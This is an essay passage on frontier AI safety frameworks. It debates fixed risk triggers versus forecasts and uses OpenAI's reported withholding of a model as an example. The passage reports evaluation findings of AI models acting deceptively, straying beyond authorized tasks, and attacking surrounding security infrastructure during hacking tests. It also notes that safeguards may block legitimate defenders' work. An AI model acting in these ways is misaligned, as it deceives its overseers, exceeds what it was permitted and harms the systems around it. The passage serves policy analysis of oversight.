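OpenAI's next well-known decision, to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, needed no forecast. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that day that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

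This case is closer to behavioral metrics than the capability cases are, because the tests concerned what the model tends to do. Earlier results would have been a poor guide. Four weeks before, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. In one test, models facing very hard hacking tasks could instead attack the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone extending those trends would have expected the next version to pass easily. The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have measured something else, but that is a reason to test each version broadly rather than rely on the trend.

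### Fixed triggers or forecasts?

A company can commit to act when a metric reaches a fixed level, or it can use its judgment about where the metric is heading. The main argument for fixed triggers is that outsiders can check little without them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Google and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and nobody can show that a company broke a commitment worded that way.

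A fixed trigger, such as 5%, leaves less room for argument about whether a reading has reached it, provided the operator has specified the prompts, the grader and the sample size. This can matter legally. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

Forecasts are easier to skew than measurements. A few weeks of readings usually can't show whether a metric is rising linearly or exponentially, so a company that doesn't want to start a fix could choose a linear forecast, which gives a later crossing date, without saying anything false. I think this is the most serious objection to leaving the decision to a forecast, because the company that makes the forecast also bears the cost of acting on it.

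Defenders of discretion can answer that a company can also rewrite a fixed trigger, as Anthropic did in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, concludes by contrast in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

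Applying a fixed trigger also requires judgment whenever the threshold is hard to measure. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the company needed expert assessments as well as test scores to decide that Astra met that definition. Safeguards that take six weeks to put in place will come too late, even if the trigger fires on time.

As supporters of fixed triggers reasonably point out, a second, lower threshold that is also binding would give developers time to act without a forecast, but how much time depends on how fast the metric drifts. In the Google example, the 18-point buffer was enough when the metric moved 3 points a month and far too small when it moved 6.

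A company can partly address the problem of motivated forecasts by committing in advance to a forecasting method, including the candidate curves, their weights and the probability at which it will act. A rule such as "we start the fix once the chance of crossing within six weeks reaches 16%" is then almost as easy to check as "we start the fix when the metric reaches 5%", provided outsiders can see the data and rerun the calculation. Scoring past forecasts would also help, but slowly, because each company has so few crossings.

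A company could also combine the two approaches by letting a forecast bring action forward but never postpone it beyond the formal trigger. Then, even if the forecast was too optimistic, the company would act no later than it would have without one. This works only if the company doesn't use the same forecast to justify raising the trigger. Google's framework partly fits this pattern. Google can raise an alert threshold as part of a response plan without changing the critical level, but it can also revise the critical levels when it reviews the framework.

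Another option is to require action unless someone can show that it's unnecessary. OpenAI does this on a small scale in its research. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its decision on Astra followed similar logic over weeks instead of minutes. But OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28.

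Acting early by default can do harm when the alarm is false. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures. OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. A company that acts early by default therefore needs a rule for lifting safeguards as well as one for applying them.

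Competition puts pressure on any of these arrangements. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a company go ahead if a competitor has already released something dangerous. When the Taskforce discussed these clauses in July 2026, the AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Google considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards when it decides how much risk a release would add. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is freely available. But Stelling and colleagues point out that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time. Neither a fixed trigger nor a good forecast protects against that if the company's own framework allows an exception.
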